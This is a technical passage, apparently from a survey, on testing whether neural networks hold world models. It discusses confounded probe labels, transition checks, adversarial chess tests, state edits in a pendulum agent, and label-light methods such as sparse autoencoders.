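A probe can also succeed by decoding a different variable from the one its labels record. Suppose an agent in a corridor moves forward one cell at every step, so that after ten steps it is always in cell 10. A probe for position will be perfect even if the hidden state contains only a count of elapsed steps or forward actions. The usual checks don't reveal the mistake, because the probe will also be perfect on new episodes and may do much worse on an untrained network.

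To separate the variables, a researcher can make the agent wait for four of the ten steps, or block its way for four steps while it keeps trying to move forward. In both cases the agent ends up in cell 6. The table shows what the original probe would then predict.

| What the hidden state tracks | Ordinary episode | Four steps waiting | Four steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
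| Forward actions | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Position | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Time and position, in separate units | 10 | 8 | 8 |

In the last row, the hidden state contains the position, but the probe still predicts it incorrectly. Time and position were identical in the training episodes, so ridge regression, which favours small weights, gave each a weight of one half. A new probe trained on episodes with delays would recover the position. The original probe's errors show that the labels were ambiguous, so finding out what the hidden state contains requires the new probe.

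For example, the labels for Aadithiyan's probe recorded whether the world model's surprise was unusually high at the current step. Current surprise explained only 52% of the variance in the probe's score, while a running count of recent surprises that gave older ones less weight explained 80%. Aadithiyan therefore interprets the signal as accumulated confusion.

The test of that interpretation compared states with similar current surprise but different errors in reconstructing the observation. With chance at 0.5, the probe scored 0.72 when the task was balancing a pole on a cart, but between 0.32 and 0.40 for a swinging pendulum. In the pendulum task, states with larger reconstruction errors tended to have slightly fewer recent surprises, so the test's labels meant something different there.

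The choice of coordinates can matter in the same way. Converting position relative to the starting point into position relative to the agent's own orientation requires multiplying the position by functions of the agent's heading, which a linear decoder can't do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode only position relative to the starting point from the ForageWorld agent, but the agent may still have had all the information needed for both kinds of position.

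### Right states, wrong transitions

Even a correct decoder of the current state leaves open whether the network knows how states follow one another. Michalenko and colleagues therefore measured transitions separately. If $f$ is the decoder, $u$ the network's update and $\delta$ the automaton's rule, they checked how often

$$f(u(h, x)) = \delta(f(h), x)$$

Testing the equation on ordinary sequences adds less than it seems to. A decoder that is right at 95% of steps must be right both before and after at least 90% of transitions, and the equation holds automatically for those. Ordinary sequences rarely reach the informative cases.

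*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) tests transitions more directly by training a decoder to predict the next state from a recurrent agent's memory and an action. At a fork where the outcome depends on which version of the environment the agent is in, the decoder reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.17 for one agent and from 0.48 to 0.28 for another. It gave no improvement for an agent without memory. The paper describes this as a decodable world model, but the memory may only identify the version of the environment, while the decoder learns what happens in each version from the real transitions it trains on.

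Another approach is to work out what kind of world a network's outputs imply. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) based their tests on the theorem that two sequences lead an automaton to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. Networks that did well on the usual measures often violated this principle in games, logic puzzles and navigation.

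Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves and called a model sound if it chose a legal move after every legal sequence. The models with the most training data chose legal moves in over 99.7% of ordinary test cases. The researchers then played against all 24 models, each time choosing the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely, and found that none of the models was sound.

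A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in about 39% of these contests. The figure rose to 67% when the contest began with 20 random moves, and to 86% when it began with 60. Much of the model's apparent knowledge of the rules therefore applied only to positions like those in human games.

Balogh and Jelasity also decoded the board from the models' last layer. When they chose moves to make this decoder fail, the model trained on human games sometimes replied with an illegal move. Only 19% of these illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, so the decoded board usually contained enough information to reject them. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have little causal connection to the models' moves. Their evidence supports this well for the last layer, but only the output layer comes after it, and the models could have used a representation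 of the board in an earlier layer.

Recurrent networks show similar gaps. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each state of a small world a random label of 0 or 1, then trained networks further on a few labelled examples. If a network organises its inputs by state, it should give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same state. On a line with five positions, an LSTM scored 0.78 for treating equal states alike and 0.92 for distinguishing different ones, where 1 is perfect. On the board game Othello, it scored 0.56 and 0.61, although about 90% of its preferred moves were legal.

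The networks tended to treat different Othello boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This grouping makes sense for a network that only has to predict the next move, and it resembles Michalenko and colleagues' merged states. The test also depends on how the network learns from new examples, so a low score doesn't prove that the board is missing from its hidden state.

Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, tested transitions by editing the internal state of TD-MPC2, an agent with a built-in world model, after it had learned to swing up a pendulum. Before the edits, its predicted trajectories over ten steps scored 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no movement. A method that looked up the most similar recorded state scored 0.28. When the researchers compared the model's predicted effect of an edit with the effect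 in the true simulator, its error was 1.61, higher than the error of 1 from predicting that the edit would have no effect.

The model predicted ordinary motion fairly well but responded incorrectly to changes. Part of the error may come from the method, which used a linear map to translate internal states into observations and whose edits may have produced abnormal states. The researchers could check this by starting the real pendulum from the altered position, letting the agent encode what it observes, and comparing predictions from the resulting state with those from the edited one.

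### Methods that need fewer labels

Researchers can use several methods to look for structure without first naming the variables. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies a hidden Markov model to the activity of recurrent agents, dividing each episode into stretches of similar activity and assigning each stretch to one of five discrete states. In an ordinary recurrent network, the activity repeated about every four steps in episodes of about 500 steps, and the states followed this rapid cycle instead of the phases of the task. In a network designed to resemble the brain's separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, the states were more stable and more informative.

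The paper concludes that the ordinary network's hidden states contain little meaningful information about the task. But a model with only five states will tend to describe the largest changes in activity, so a fast cycle could hide a weaker signal about the task's phase. A probe for the phase would test this. The method still needs labels at a later stage, because researchers have to know the phases to judge whether the five states match them.

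A sparse dictionary, usually learned by a network called a sparse autoencoder, describes each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k, \quad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

Researchers then look at when each direction $d_k$ is active and try to name it. They have used this method mainly on language models, and it is uncertain how well it would work on recurrent agents. It could reveal variables that nobody had thought to label, but it shares some of the weaknesses of linear probes. For example, Csordás and colleagues' smallest GRUs store the symbol at each position at a different scale rather than in a separate direction, so a dictionary would probably not separate the symbols cleanly.

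A dictionary that minimises reconstruction error may also miss signals that account for little of the hidden state's variance. Aadithiyan's confusion direction was at about 88 degrees to the space spanned by the 50 highest-variance directions, so a method that kept only those 50 would have discarded it. Naming a direction raises the problem of correlated variables again. A direction that is active whenever the agent is eight steps into a corridor could represent time or position, and telling which would require the same delayed episodes.

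A language model can also serve as a decoder, taking another network's activations and answering questions such as "What has the agent seen?" This allows more open questions than a fixed set of labels, but researchers still have to train the decoder on hidden states paired with correct descriptions. For an agent, those descriptions would probably come from the simulator and mention only what the researchers chose to include. A language model has also learned what mazes and houses are usually like, so it could give a plausible answer even when the hidden state doesn't contain the answer, much as image decoders fill in missing scenery.

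The paired episodes that expose an image decoder's guesses would work here too. If researchers swap the hidden states between the two episodes, the decoder's answers should swap as well. Some questions should also contain a false assumption, such as asking where the agent saw a red door when there wasn't one. If the decoder describes the door anyway, it is not getting its answer from the hidden state.
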